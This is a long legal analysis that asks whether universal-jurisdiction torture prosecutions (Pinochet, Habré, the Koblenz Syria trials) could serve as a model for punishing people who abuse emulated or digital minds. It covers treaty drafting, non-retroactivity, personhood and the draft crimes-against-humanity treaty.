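# Universal jurisdiction prosecutions for torture as a model for punishing those who abuse digital minds

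## The torture treaty, the three prosecutions and the digital victim

Universal jurisdiction is a state's power to try a crime committed abroad, by a foreigner, against foreigners. Normally, a state's courts can try a crime only if it happened on the state's territory or if the suspect or victim is one of its nationals. The Federal Judicial Center's *Universal Jurisdiction*, a guide from the research agency of the United States federal courts, traces the doctrine to piracy on the high seas. It reports that more than 75 percent of UN member states now let their courts use it for at least one of four crimes: war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture.

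For torture, states have a duty to act as well as the power to do so. The 1984 Convention against Torture, a UN treaty, defines torture, requires states to make it a crime, and obliges the state where a suspect is found to submit the case to its own prosecutors unless it extradites him. Articles 5 to 8 set out this duty to extradite or prosecute, which applies wherever the torture happened. Under this treaty, or under national laws with the same reach, Augusto Pinochet of Chile, Hissène Habré of Chad and two Syrian intelligence men have had to answer in foreign courts to charges of atrocities at home. All the victims in those cases were human beings. No court has yet had to consider whether the same law could apply to someone who torments a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs as software, if such a thing can exist.

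### Why states accepted it for torture

Most crimes don't need universal jurisdiction, because the police of the country where they happen have good reason to catch the offender. But when torture happens in a government's own cells, the state best placed to prosecute usually employs the torturer. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Working Group on a Draft Convention against Torture* (1984), some of the delegates drafting the Convention wanted the state holding a suspect to stay free to refuse extradition to the country where the torture took place, because they doubted that country would really punish him.

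States took years to agree on universal jurisdiction for torture. In the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Question of the Human Rights of All Persons Subjected to Any Form* (1978), a digest of governments' comments on an early draft, the United States called a duty to prosecute or extradite one of the most effective ways to deter torturers. The Soviet Union replied, in effect, that the law of many states did not allow a foreign court to judge crimes committed on their territory. By the last drafting session, in early 1984, no delegation still opposed universal jurisdiction, though some had doubts. Uruguay kept its legal reservations and warned that the clause might make it hard for its government to join. Australia was still unsure that the provisions were desirable or practical, but accepted them because it wanted a strong treaty soon. Brazil had proposed giving first claim to states with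 a tie to the crime, but did not insist, and the group adopted the articles unchanged.

The mechanism's familiarity probably helped. Delegates asked for wording as close as possible to earlier treaties on aircraft hijacking, attacks on civil aviation and hostage-taking, so states were extending a mechanism they had already accepted to one more crime. Torture differs from hijacking, which troubles nearly every government, in that some governments employ the torturers. A state that joined was therefore exposing its own officers to arrest abroad. Advocates of a treaty to protect digital minds could presumably ask for the same kind of extension, and might meet less resistance over private operators than over security services. This is speculation, but the drafting history gives it some support.

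Belgium sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, for neither trying Habré nor handing him over. In *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), the judges held that all parties to the torture treaty share an interest in seeing that torturers do not escape punishment, whatever the nationality of the offender or the victims and wherever the acts occurred. Each party owes every other party the duty to prosecute or extradite, so Belgium could sue without proving any special stake in the case. The UN's Special Rapporteur on torture had already told the UN Human Rights Council in a report that torturers should have no safe haven anywhere in the world. The Court's reasoning would also suit a victim with no nationality, and a digital mind might well have none.

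### What counts as torture

Under Article 1 of the Convention, torture has four elements. Somebody must suffer severe pain or suffering, physical or mental. The person responsible must inflict it intentionally, and must do so for a purpose such as getting information or a confession, or punishing or intimidating someone, or for a reason based on discrimination. A public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, must inflict it, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. Pain that comes only from lawful punishment does not count.

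Lawyers still argue over whether a torturer must mean to cause severe pain or only mean to do the act that causes it. *Convention against Torture*, a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes this as an area of ambiguity. The distinction could decide a trial in which the alleged victim is software, because the defendant might insist, perhaps sincerely, that he thought its screams were only output. It hardly matters with a human victim, because nobody can plausibly claim not to know that electric shocks hurt.

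### Pinochet, Habré and Koblenz

| Proceeding | Dates | Court | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinochet | October 1998 to March 2000 | English courts, up to the House of Lords, on an extradition request from Spain | Torture and conspiracy to torture; also murder and hostage-taking in Spain's second warrant | The Lords rejected immunity for torture on 24 March 1999. A magistrate approved extradition on 8 October 1999. The Home Secretary released him on medical grounds on 2 March 2000. |
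| Habré | First complaint January 2000; trial from 20 July 2015; appeal judgment 27 April 2017 | Extraordinary African Chambers, Dakar | Crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture | Life imprisonment on 30 May 2016. The appeal chamber upheld the sentence but acquitted him of rape. |
| Koblenz (Anwar R. and Eyad A.) | April 2020 to January 2022 | Higher Regional Court, Koblenz, Germany | Crimes against humanity, with murder and other offences in Anwar R.'s case; aiding and abetting in Eyad A.'s | Eyad A.: four and a half years, 24 February 2021. Anwar R.: life imprisonment, 13 January 2022. |

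Spain wanted to try Pinochet, and the English courts had only to decide whether to send him there, so his case was not strictly a prosecution. According to Gattini's *Pinochet Cases* (2007), the proceedings were the first in which opponents of a former dictator successfully challenged his impunity before the supreme court of a foreign state on grounds of international law. Pinochet flew home after the Home Secretary released him, and died in December 2006 without facing trial.

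Habré did face trial, in an unusually large case. Amnesty International's *Chad* (2017) counts 69 victims, 23 witnesses and 10 experts who testified. But no ordinary Senegalese court tried him. In 2010 the court of justice of the Economic Community of West African States, a regional bloc, found that Senegal's new retroactive laws might violate his rights and that Senegal should arrange special international proceedings. Senegal and the African Union then signed an agreement on 22 August 2012 to set up a special court, as the International Crimes Database's *Belgium v. Senegal* records. Human Rights Watch's *Chad Court Upholds Habre Conviction* (2017) dates the court's inauguration to February 2013 and places it within the Senegalese court system. The appeal judgment is final, according to *Court upholds life sentence for Chad's Habre on appeal*. The conviction is therefore stronger evidence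 of what a state can do with a continental organisation's support and a specially created court than of what it can do with only its ordinary judges and prosecutors.

Koblenz comes closer to the everyday model. Human Rights Watch, which monitored the trial, explains that German law lets prosecutors pursue grave international crimes with no link to Germany, and that an ordinary higher regional court hears the cases. The charge makes the comparison harder. The court convicted Anwar R., who ran the investigations section of a Damascus detention centre, of a crime against humanity, meaning a listed act, such as murder or torture, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The English text of the court's announcement, SCM's *Life imprisonment due to crimes committed against humanity and murder* (2022), lists torture as one of several forms the crime took,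 alongside killing, unlawful detention, rape and sexual assault. The German original, Oberlandesgericht Koblenz's *Lebenslange Haft u.a. wegen Verbrechens gegen die Menschlichkeit* (2022), ties his acts to an extensive and systematic attack. The Marburg research centre ICWC notes that Eyad A., who had helped to deliver protesters to the same building, went to prison for aiding a crime under the same article of Germany's code of international crimes.

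So neither Syrian stood trial for torture as the Convention defines it. The prosecutors had to prove a wider attack on civilians, which the Convention does not require. The Koblenz charge would therefore not cover an officer who tortured one dissident outside any such attack, even though the act would be torture under Article 1.

### Two senses of precedent

People can call these cases precedents in two senses. To a lawyer, a precedent is a ruling that later courts may, and sometimes must, rely on. To a campaigner, it is a practical model, and others can copy the way a former president was brought to trial.

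The three cases carry less legal weight than their fame suggests. The House of Lords denied Pinochet immunity by six votes to one, but each judge wrote his own opinion, and Gattini finds it "difficult, if not impossible" to detect common ground among the six. When torture victims later sued Saudi Arabia and its officials for damages, the Lords declined to extend the Pinochet decision because it had concerned criminal proceedings under the Convention. A German trial court issued the Koblenz verdict, so judges in other countries may find it persuasive but need not follow it. None of the three decisions settles what kind of being can be a victim of torture, because nobody in those courtrooms had a reason to raise the question.

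The torture prosecutions are more likely to help digital minds, if they help at all, as practical examples for prosecutors than as legal precedent. For 2024, the Federal Judicial Center counts 27 convictions involving universal jurisdiction and 36 new prosecutions in 16 countries. These figures don't show that prosecutors were copying the cases in Dakar or Koblenz, and many of the defendants are minor figures who happened to be living in the prosecuting state. But prosecutors now have working examples of how to build such a case, and they can copy the methods even if no judge has approved their use in cases with digital victims.

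### Digital minds and emulated minds

Engineers might build a digital mind as an AI system or copy one from a brain. A copied mind, called an emulated mind, reproduces in software how a particular person's brain works, closely enough that it remembers what the person remembers and reacts as the person would.

Nobody has emulated a human mind, and work so far has focused on much smaller brains. In 2024 an international group of laboratories published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Simulations based on the fly's wiring can reproduce some simple circuits, such as those for feeding and grooming. But a wiring diagram leaves out a lot, including much of what sets the strength of each connection and the chemical signals that change how the whole brain works. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm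 *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, and for decades afterwards their models reproduced only parts of what the worm does.

Philosophers and neuroscientists remain split in late 2026 on whether a digital copy of a brain would feel anything, even if the engineering worked. Functionalists hold that a mind is a matter of organisation, so software that goes through the same steps as a brain in pain is itself in pain. Others think that experience depends on what carries out those steps, and some of them think it requires living tissue. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system, conclude that a perfect emulation on conventional chips might feel almost nothing while behaving exactly like the original. A court could not settle the matter by observing the copy, because both camps expect it to behave as if it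 were in pain.

The same dispute arises over whether present AI systems have experiences. It is harder to settle there because a language model has learned from human writing how people talk about pain, so its reports are poor evidence either way. An emulated mind is easier to present to a judge as a victim, and a sensible place to begin, because it at least has an original whose capacity to suffer nobody doubts.

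### The officer and the thousand copies

An officer of State A's security service obtains the emulated mind of a dissident. He rents servers in State B, runs 1,000 copies there and tortures them for information. Parallel copies would suit an interrogator because each starts out knowing what the dissident knew, and he can try a different method on each. The officer later travels to State C, which is a party to the Convention. State C is then the forum state, meaning its courts would have to try the case.

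The facts are chosen to favor the prosecution. The officer works for a state and wants information, so the case easily meets the Convention's requirements for an official and a purpose. The open questions are whether the copies suffer, whether he meant them to, and whether the law's "victim" includes a digital mind.

The digital case differs from the Chadian and Syrian cases, where the state that employed the torturers also contained the cells. The servers are in State B, which does not employ the abusers and whose authorities may not know what is running on them.

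If a private operator did the same thing for money, with no official involved, Article 1 would not cover him. The drafters chose this limit knowingly. In its 1978 comments, the United States argued that the public-official requirement would calm fears that international criminal law was intruding on domestic affairs. It added that where no official was involved in the torture, national police would very probably catch and punish the torturer anyway. France objected, unsuccessfully, that torture deserves condemnation in itself, so the definition should not depend on who commits it or why.

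The American argument is reasonable for human victims, since every country punishes assault, but much less so for digital minds, which nobody was considering in 1978. If State B's criminal law treats the copies as data, its police have no crime to investigate, and the operator may be just a paying customer of the company that owns the servers. Prosecutors could try to argue that State B's officials acquiesced, but only if those officials knew of the abuse, and probably only if they had a legal duty to stop it. A state that treats the copies as data will not think its officials have that duty.

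## Making the abuse a crime that foreign courts can try

State C can charge the officer only with something that was already a crime when he did it. This principle, called non-retroactivity, is a matter of fairness, because people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. It seldom matters for murder or theft, which every country has long punished, but it matters a great deal when a foreign court wants to try a torturer. Besides a law against torture at home, the foreign state needs a law that gives its courts power over torture in other countries, and many states didn't pass such a law until the 1980s or later.

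### Why most of the charges against Pinochet fell

Spain's request for Pinochet's extradition was subject to double criminality, the rule that a state may extradite a suspect only for conduct that is a crime in both that state and the one requesting him. Torture committed abroad became a crime in the United Kingdom on 29 September 1988, when section 134 of the Criminal Justice Act came into force. Pinochet had seized power in September 1973, and most of the torture that Spain alleged happened in 1973 and 1974. Almost all of the case would fail if the conduct had to be a crime in the United Kingdom when it happened, but the whole case could stand if it only had to be one by the time Spain requested his extradition.

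In the lower court, the Lord Chief Justice thought that the conduct only had to be a crime in Britain by the date of the extradition request, and so did the one law lord who mentioned the point when the House of Lords first heard the case. At the second hearing, *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999), usually called Pinochet No 3, the Lords decided that it had to be a crime in Britain when it took place. Lord Browne-Wilkinson admitted that one key phrase in the Extradition Act, taken alone, is more easily read as referring to the date of the request. But the Act also required magistrates to ask whether the evidence would justify a trial if the crime "had taken place" in Britain, and no British court could have tried a man in 1975 for something that became an offence in 1988. Extradition law had used the date of the conduct since 1870, and he found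 no sign in the records that anyone had discussed changing it.

The prosecutors were partly responsible for this. At the first hearing they relied only on acts between the coup and Pinochet's retirement as head of state in March 1990, and hardly anyone discussed the date of the British law. For the second hearing they extended the alleged conspiracy back to January 1972, before he was head of state and could claim immunity on that basis. His lawyers responded by reviving the argument about dates, which then applied to the later years as well.

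The prosecution's list of charges ran up to number 32, with no number 7. Four survived, two of them only in part:

- Charge 30, a single act of torture on 24 June 1989.
- Charge 2, conspiracy to torture, for the period after 29 September 1988.
- Charge 4, torture and conspiracy to torture, for the same period, along with any plotting in Spain to murder or torture people there.
- Charge 9, a conspiracy in Spain in 1975 and 1976 to murder someone in Spain.

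Spain alleged about 4,000 victims. In its request, it dated only about 130 of the offences to between 1977 and 1990, and identified three that took place after the British law took effect. The ruling that Pinochet had no immunity for torture therefore applied to only a small part of the case.

Charge 9 survived because it didn't depend on the 1988 law. An Act of 1861 already made it a crime to plot a murder in England, and the plotting had allegedly happened in Spain, so Spain wanted him for a crime on its own soil. Prosecutors couldn't rely on older law for the torture in Chile. Lord Hope explained that physical torture had always been some form of assault or wounding in English law, but English courts had no power over an assault in Santiago. A state could easily leave the same gap in a law protecting digital minds. If State C made it a crime to torment them but didn't cover servers abroad,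 its prosecutors could do nothing about copies running in State B.

Lord Millett would have avoided the problem. He thought that by 1973 customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, already let any state try large-scale torture carried out as government policy. Custom is part of English common law, so on his view the courts needed no statute. The conduct had to break a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart, and be grave and extensive enough to amount to an attack on the international legal order. The other judges held that an English court needed an Act of Parliament before it could try such a case. Even if they had agreed with him, his argument would give little help to the dissident's copies. A thousand victims might satisfy the condition about scale, but custom develops from what states do, and no state has yet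 dealt with the torture of a digital mind.

### Senegal's late law and the special court

Senegal had joined the Convention in 1986 but had not passed the laws needed to apply it. An investigating judge in Dakar charged Habré in February 2000, but an appeal court threw the case out within five months. Senegal's criminal code did not mention crimes against humanity, and Senegalese law did not list torture among the acts abroad for which its courts could try a foreigner. The country's highest court upheld the dismissal in March 2001, ruling that the Convention could not take effect in Senegal without legislation.

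The African Union asked Senegal in July 2006 to try Habré on behalf of Africa, and Senegal amended its criminal law and constitution in 2007 and 2008. The new provisions let its courts try acts that were crimes under international law when they were committed, even if they had not been crimes under Senegalese law. Habré complained to the Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) that Senegal was rewriting the law to convict him. Senegal replied that it had not charged him under the new provisions, so it had not violated his rights. The court found in *Hissein Habré v. Republic of Senegal* (2010) that the danger to his rights was real enough to rule on, because Senegal had appointed an investigating magistrate, received money for a trial, and reportedly taken his passport and confined him to his house.

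The judges then reached an odd compromise. Senegal could not try Habré in its ordinary courts, but it could try him through, in one English translation, "an ad hoc special procedure of an international character". They based this on Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966. Article 15 forbids convicting anyone of something that was not an offence "under national or international law" at the time, but it preserves trials for acts that were then criminal under general principles of law. The judges accepted that international law had treated Habré's alleged acts as crimes in the 1980s, though Senegalese law had not. They believed international custom left such cases to specially created courts. Spiga (2011), in *Non-retroactivity of criminal law*, notes that the objection covered both halves of Senegal's reform, the new crimes and the new power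 to try acts abroad.

A new court doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't change the date on which the acts became crimes. If international law already forbade them in 1982, Article 15 let an ordinary Senegalese court convict Habré. If it did not, a special court would be punishing him retroactively too. Hessbruegge (2011), in *ECOWAS Court Judgment in Habré v. Senegal Complicates Prosecution*, objects that the judges failed to separate whether Senegal had jurisdiction from whether Habré's acts had been criminal. He also doubts the custom they relied on. Israel, for example, tried Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in its ordinary courts for crimes committed before Israel existed. The ban on retroactive punishment exists to give people notice, and Hessbruegge argues that a person has notice if he could have known that the world already regarded his acts as criminal.

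The ruling can still be defended as a way to protect the fairness of the trial. A government that rewrites its criminal code with one defendant in mind ought to worry people, and judges from abroad make a political trial less likely. But neither reason affects when the acts became crimes.

The distinction looks even less clear in the case of the court that Senegal and the African Union then set up for Habré inside the Senegalese court system. Hybrid Justice's *Extraordinary African Chambers* records that Senegalese law applied to matters the court's statute did not cover. The court's main international feature was that a judge from another African country presided at trial and on appeal. Human Rights Watch and the International Commission of Jurists (2026) describe the outcome as the first time one country's domestic courts convicted another country's former leader under universal jurisdiction.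 If they are right to call the court domestic, Senegal did very nearly what the ECOWAS judges had told it not to do. The special court also did not remove the difficulty about dates. Seelinger, Fenwick and Alrabe (2020), in *Sexual Violence, the Principle of Legality, and the Trial of Hissène Habré*, discuss the need to revise the charges to respect the rule that an act is a crime only if the law made it one at the time.

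A special court for the officer would help less. The court that tried Habré had law to apply, because by the 1980s states had condemned torture in a series of instruments. If the existing ban on torturing a "person" doesn't already cover copies, a panel of international judges in 2050 will have no more law to apply than the magistrates of State C.

### Torture or crime against humanity

Even if State C passed all the necessary laws in time, its prosecutors would still have to choose between two charges, and that choice would determine whom they could prosecute.

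Torture under the Convention is the easier charge to prove against the officer. A single act is enough, as Lord Browne-Wilkinson pointed out in Pinochet No 3, so prosecutors could choose the best-documented copy and leave out the other 999. His post in State A's security service meets the requirement of official involvement, and the Convention rules out the defence that he was following orders.

Crime against humanity, the charge in Koblenz, is harder to prosecute. Germany's code of international crimes came into force in 2002, so it already applied when Anwar R. ran his interrogations in 2011 and 2012. But the charge also requires a wider attack on civilians, which can be hard to prove, as the Lords' disagreement over what remained of the Pinochet case suggests. Lord Hope thought the surviving torture charge could be read as the last part of a policy that went back to the 1970s. Lord Goff,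 dissenting, found it very difficult to see a systematic campaign in one charged act from 1989 and two uncharged ones from October 1988.

The prosecutors' best course against the officer would be to prove that State A was already rounding up and torturing human dissidents, and that his interrogations were part of that campaign. The population under attack would then be human, and the only doubt would be whether each copy is a "person". If there was no wider campaign, they would have to argue that the copies themselves are a civilian population. The defence would reply that he had attacked one man a thousand times, and that one man isn't a population. The prosecutors could answer that the copies stop being identical once they start running, since each goes through its own interrogation and remembers it. That answer seems right as a description of what happened, but no court has ever had to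 decide whether people who shared a single past until recently count as one or many.

The requirement that a torturer act in an official capacity would normally protect a private operator from a torture charge. The UK Supreme Court extended its reach in 2019, when it held in the case of Agnes Reeves Taylor that section 134 can apply to members of an armed group that controls territory and carries out the functions of a government there. A hosting company does not govern territory. One could argue that a firm with complete control over a simulated world is the only government its inhabitants have, but that argument would be hard to make in a criminal court because the ruling depended on control of actual territory.

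A person can be charged with crimes against humanity without being a state official. In 2021 a Frankfurt court convicted an Iraqi member of Islamic State, which was not a recognised state, of genocide and crimes against humanity over the enslavement and death of a Yazidi child in Iraq. According to Perfil's *La ONU prepara una nueva convención internacional*, an Argentine commentary on the UN treaty talks, the definition with most support covers attacks that further the policy "of a state or of an organisation". Lawyers disagree about what counts as an organisation. In a 2010 International Criminal Court decision on Kenya, most of the judges asked whether a group was capable of carrying out such an attack, while a dissenting judge thought the group had to resemble a state. A company that tormented thousands of emulated minds as a line of business might pass the majority's test but would almost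 certainly fail the dissenter's, and a man doing it alone from his flat would fail both.

The company would also have a better defence than the officer. Its only victims are digital, so the prosecutors couldn't point to an attack on a human population, and would have to persuade the court to read both "person" and "civilian population" more widely than anyone has before. They would also have to show who was responsible. *Coercion without contact*, a 2026 Torture Journal editorial about human victims of surveillance and similar technologies, describes how states, companies, vendors and automated systems can jointly cause severe suffering without anyone touching the victim, which makes it hard to hold any one of them to account.

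### Can a copy be a "person"?

The Convention defines torture as something done to "a person" but does not define "person". The prosecution would first point out that the rest of the definition is broad, covering "any act" and including mental suffering, which a victim can experience without a body. It would then argue that states wrote the treaty to prevent a kind of suffering, and that if a copy suffers in that way, it should not be excluded because of what it is made of. International courts sometimes allow the meaning of a treaty's words to expand over time. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua included tourism, which the signatories can hardly have had in mind.

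The defence would probably have the stronger argument under present law. The Convention's preamble refers to the rights of "all members of the human family" and traces them to the dignity of "the human person". Courts also let the definition of a crime evolve much less than the terms of a treaty about river traffic, because someone may go to prison as a result. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires judges to construe crimes strictly, not to extend them by analogy, and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The German code would be harder still for the prosecution, because its German text punishes anyone who tortures "einen Menschen", a human being.

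In Pinochet No 3, the judges refused to stretch the definition of a crime. Spain accused Pinochet of conspiring to take hostages. British law defined hostage-taking as holding one person to force another to do something, but Spain alleged that his men had threatened prisoners with harm to people outside. That was the reverse of the offence, so the charge failed, even though nobody doubted that such threats would be a serious wrong.

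Lord Hope added that the threats looked to him like a form of mental torture, which suggests a charge that wouldn't require the court to decide what a copy is. If the officer told the living dissident what was happening to his copies, or made the man's wife watch, he may have tortured a human being. This charge would leave the copies' own suffering unpunished, and it wouldn't work if the officer kept the interrogations secret, but it is probably still the most promising one that existing law offers.

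Lawyers have written little about emulated minds as victims of crime. The nearest work concerns private law. In *The Law Of The Upload*, Marinotti and Lubin (2024) take their example from *Upload*, a television comedy in which a company runs the minds of dead customers. In an abridged version from 2021, JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, they ask how the law could deny such minds personhood even assuming they are as conscious as living people. The uploads in the series cannot own property or make contracts. The company owns whatever they create, and whoever pays for the account can freeze, alter or delete them. Each gave up legal personhood in the terms of service, which the hero accepted while dying on a hospital trolley. Because the courts no longer treat them as persons, their mistreatment is not grounds for striking down the contract.

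Marinotti and Lubin's article is about copyright and contract, and its evidence is a comedy series, so a prosecutor can't learn from it whether a torture charge would succeed. But it does show how ordinary commercial law could leave an emulated mind with no standing to complain, even if nobody had decided that such minds don't matter. A private operator could exploit this by showing the police a signed agreement and asking them to treat the matter as a subscription dispute. Marinotti and Lubin are also wary of campaigners who turn immediately to human rights law. In the series, activists fight for everyone's right to be uploaded but ignore how the company treats people afterwards.

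Some American states have begun to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that bars personhood for artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things. Bills introduced in Missouri and Ohio in 2025 went further and proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient by law, and an Oklahoma legislator filed a bill against AI personhood for the 2026 session.

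A legislature that bans personhood for AI systems could still make cruelty to digital minds a crime, without calling the victim a person. Idaho denies personhood to dogs, and torturing one is still a crime there. A declaration that AI systems are not sentient would be a greater obstacle, because every charge discussed here requires suffering, and a court bound by the declaration could not find any. These bans and declarations are state laws, so they would not govern a federal trial for torture abroad, which is a federal offence. They might matter in extradition, because American courts have sometimes decided whether conduct is a crime in the United States by looking to the law of the state where the suspect was found, or to the law of most states. If enough states refuse to recognise digital minds as victims, a court might conclude that the foreign charge has no American equivalent.

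It is also unclear whether laws about "artificial intelligence" apply to a copied human. The prosecution could argue that nobody designed the dissident's intelligence, since he grew up with it and a machine merely reproduces it. The defence could reply that software on a rented server is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if it isn't AI, it must be an inanimate object, which Idaho's law also excludes. The copy could argue that it remembers being a person whom the law protected, and ask when that protection ended. This argument is weaker while the original is alive, because he still holds his passport and legal identity, and a thousand copies can't all inherit them. An AI system built from scratch has no such past, and the American laws explicitly exclude it, so its only realistic hope of protection is a new offence written to cover AI systems.

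### Abuse from 2040, a law in 2045, an arrest in 2050

In a hypothetical case, the officer starts torturing copies in January 2040 and continues until State C arrests him in 2050. On 1 January 2045 State C makes it a crime to torture a digital mind anywhere in the world. It has had an ordinary Convention offence of torture since long before 2040. The results below come from applying the reasoning of the Lords and of Article 15 to these facts.

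| Conduct | What State C can do in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Torture of copies, 2040 to 2044 | Nothing under the 2045 law. It can use the older torture offence only if "person" already included a copy. |
| Torture of copies, 2045 to 2050 | Charge it under the 2045 law. |
| An agreement in 2040 to torture copies, still in force in 2046 | Charge the period from 2045 onward, if its law covers conspiracies made abroad. |
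| Torture of the living dissident in 2039 to make him submit to a brain scan | Charge it under the older torture offence. |
| Theft of the scan from a clinic's computers in 2039 | Probably nothing itself, but it can extradite him to the country where the theft happened if both countries already punished such thefts. |

If the officer had deleted every copy in December 2044, State C could not prosecute him under its new law, however complete his records were. The rule goes by calendar dates, which suits human victims better than digital ones, because an emulated mind might run faster than a brain. At a hundred times normal speed, a copy that he tortured without a break from the start of 2040 to the end of 2044 would have experienced 500 years of torture before the offence existed.

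The new law might weaken the older charge. The officer's lawyers would argue that the legislature would not have needed to pass it if "person" already included digital minds. Legislators can guard against this by stating that the new offence does not narrow the old one, though judges would still have to decide what the old one meant.

Suppose that State B, where the servers are, outlawed such abuse in 2042 and now asks State C to extradite the officer. Under the Lords' rule, State C could send him for trial only for acts since 2045, when both countries had the offence. If State C's courts looked instead to the date of the request, as the Lord Chief Justice had done, the officer could face trial for everything since 2042. In Pinochet No 3 the Lords were interpreting a British statute, so another country can write the broader rule into its own extradition law. That would not be retroactive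 punishment, because State B would try him under a law that was in force when he acted.

The International Court of Justice held in Habré's case that a state's duty to prosecute covers only torture committed after the Convention came into force for that state. If states amended the Convention in 2045 to include digital victims, the duty to prosecute their abusers would presumably cover only abuse committed after that.

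All of this favours legislating early, before anyone can emulate a human mind. The main obstacle is that few legislators will spend time on an offence nobody can yet commit. But no government or company would yet have a practice of its own to defend.

### The draft treaty on crimes against humanity

States are now negotiating a treaty that could help them prosecute the private operator. Human Rights Watch's *Support Builds to Protect Children from Crimes Against Humanity* (2026) explains that no dedicated treaty yet obliges states to prosecute or extradite people suspected of crimes against humanity, the way the Convention does for suspected torturers. A state without a law like Germany's can therefore let a man like Anwar R. live there undisturbed.

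The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, finished a draft treaty on crimes against humanity in 2019, with a preamble and 15 articles. *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (Wetzel, 2026) recounts that the project then stalled for five years, until the General Assembly voted in December 2024 to open formal negotiations. A preparatory committee first met in January 2026, and 63 countries had proposed amendments by June. More than 80 states spoke when the Assembly's legal committee debated the treaty on 12 and 13 October 2026. The negotiating conference will meet in 2028 and 2029, and is planned to finish in the second year.

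The treaty's final text is uncertain. The draft takes most of its definition of the crime from the Rome Statute, and China objects. In Viet Nam News' *Combating crimes against humanity must comply with UN Charter, int'l law* (2026), the Chinese envoy Sun Lei argues that the definition does not represent a consensus because over a third of UN members never joined the Rome Statute. He also says the Commission's articles do not count even as a first draft of the treaty. According to Perfil, African states want the list of crimes to include colonialism and the plunder of resources.

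If the treaty keeps roughly its present form, it would help prosecutors in a case against a company. Member states would have to act when they found a suspect on their territory, even if he had never worked for a government. Under the draft, states would also be expected to make companies themselves liable, where appropriate and subject to their own law. A treaty finished in 2029 could be in force in many countries by 2040, in which case the officer and the operator could not object that the law took effect after they acted.

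The draft treaty would not settle whether copies count as victims. It refers to torture inflicted on "a person" during an attack on "any civilian population", the same words that cause the difficulty now. Governments are willing to discuss who needs special protection. Human Rights Watch counts 16 that want the treaty to recognise persecution on grounds of age, and 14 that want a new crime of recruiting children to take part in an attack, but all of these proposals concern human beings. A delegation could propose a definition of "person" that included digital minds, but it would be asking governments to protect victims who don't yet exist, when they have not yet agreed on what the crime is.

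## Bringing the complaint when the victim cannot

Once State C has a suitable offence, someone still has to tell its prosecutors what the officer did, and press them if they are reluctant to act. Survivors did much of this work in the cases against Habré and Anwar R. The dissident's copies would struggle to do any of it, because they run on servers the officer controls and he can erase a copy's memory of an interrogation as soon as it ends. But starting a case is separate from representing the victims in it, and someone who was never a victim can start one.

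### How the three cases began

The Pinochet case started with Spanish prosecutors acting outside their official roles. On 28 March 1996 the Progressive Union of Prosecutors, a professional association, filed a complaint of genocide and terrorism against Argentina's former military rulers, and in early July it filed another about Chile. Wilson, in *Spanish Criminal Prosecutions Use International Human Rights Law to Battle Impunity*, explains that the association's complaint was enough to start the criminal process, although it was not an official decision to prosecute.

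Spanish law at the time also let any citizen join a criminal case as a private prosecutor, whether or not the crime had harmed them, through the *acción popular*, or popular action. They could continue even if the public prosecutor wanted to stop. The political party United Left joined the Argentine case this way. That case began with fewer than ten named victims and had more than 300 by January 1997. In the Chilean case, according to the document collection Archivo Chile, the prosecutors' association identified seven Spanish victims, and a Spanish foundation named after Salvador Allende, the president Pinochet overthrew, then brought a popular action naming more than 3,000 people. Chileans could also file, because a 1958 treaty on dual citizenship gave them the same access to Spanish courts as Spaniards.

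The right to continue without the public prosecutor proved essential. Pigrau Solé records in *The Pinochet Case in Spain* that the state prosecutors dropped their neutral position in December 1997 and then appealed unsuccessfully against one order after another. If they had controlled the case, Spain might have had no open investigation to support the warrant on which British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998. Human Rights Watch's *Spain* (2006) found that victims or non-governmental organisations had started every universal jurisdiction case in the country until then.

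Spain has since closed this route with a law of March 2014 that allows only the injured party or the public prosecutor to start such a case. More than fifty Socialist members of parliament challenged the law, arguing among other things that it abandoned victims who could not bring an action themselves, or did not want to. In *STC 140/2018*, Spain's Constitutional Court agreed that the law narrowed universal jurisdiction, but held that legislators have wide freedom to decide who can go to court and how. It upheld the law on 20 December 2018, as *La constitucionalidad de la LO 1/2014 relativa a la jurisdicción universal* (2020) recounts. If State C had a similar law, the copies would depend entirely on its public prosecutors to bring a case.

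Habré's victims went to court themselves. In January 2000 a group of Chadians filed a complaint with an investigating judge in Dakar and became civil parties, meaning victims with their own rights to take part in a criminal trial. The local prosecutor's office backed them at first and asked for proceedings on 27 January, and the judge charged Habré a week later. Other victims filed a complaint in Belgium, where a judge investigated for four years and issued an arrest warrant in September 2005. The Belgian complaint kept the case going after Senegal's courts had dropped the first one, and it led to the extradition request that Belgium later took to the International Court of Justice.

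German prosecutors opened a structural investigation in September 2011, before anyone had accused Anwar R. or Eyad A. Such an investigation collects evidence about the crimes in a conflict before there is a particular suspect. In 2015 Anwar R. asked the Berlin police to protect him from Syrian agents who he believed were following him, and told them about his old job. Eyad A. described his work for the secret service in an asylum interview in 2018. Aboueldahab and Langmack, in *Universal Jurisdiction Cases in Germany*, attribute the discovery of the two men to a mixture of luck, the men's openness and good cooperation between agencies. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation in Berlin, supported witnesses whose testimony helped prosecutors obtain the arrest warrants. At least 17 survivors joined the trial of Anwar R. as co-plaintiffs, the German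 equivalent of civil parties, but none joined the case against Eyad A.

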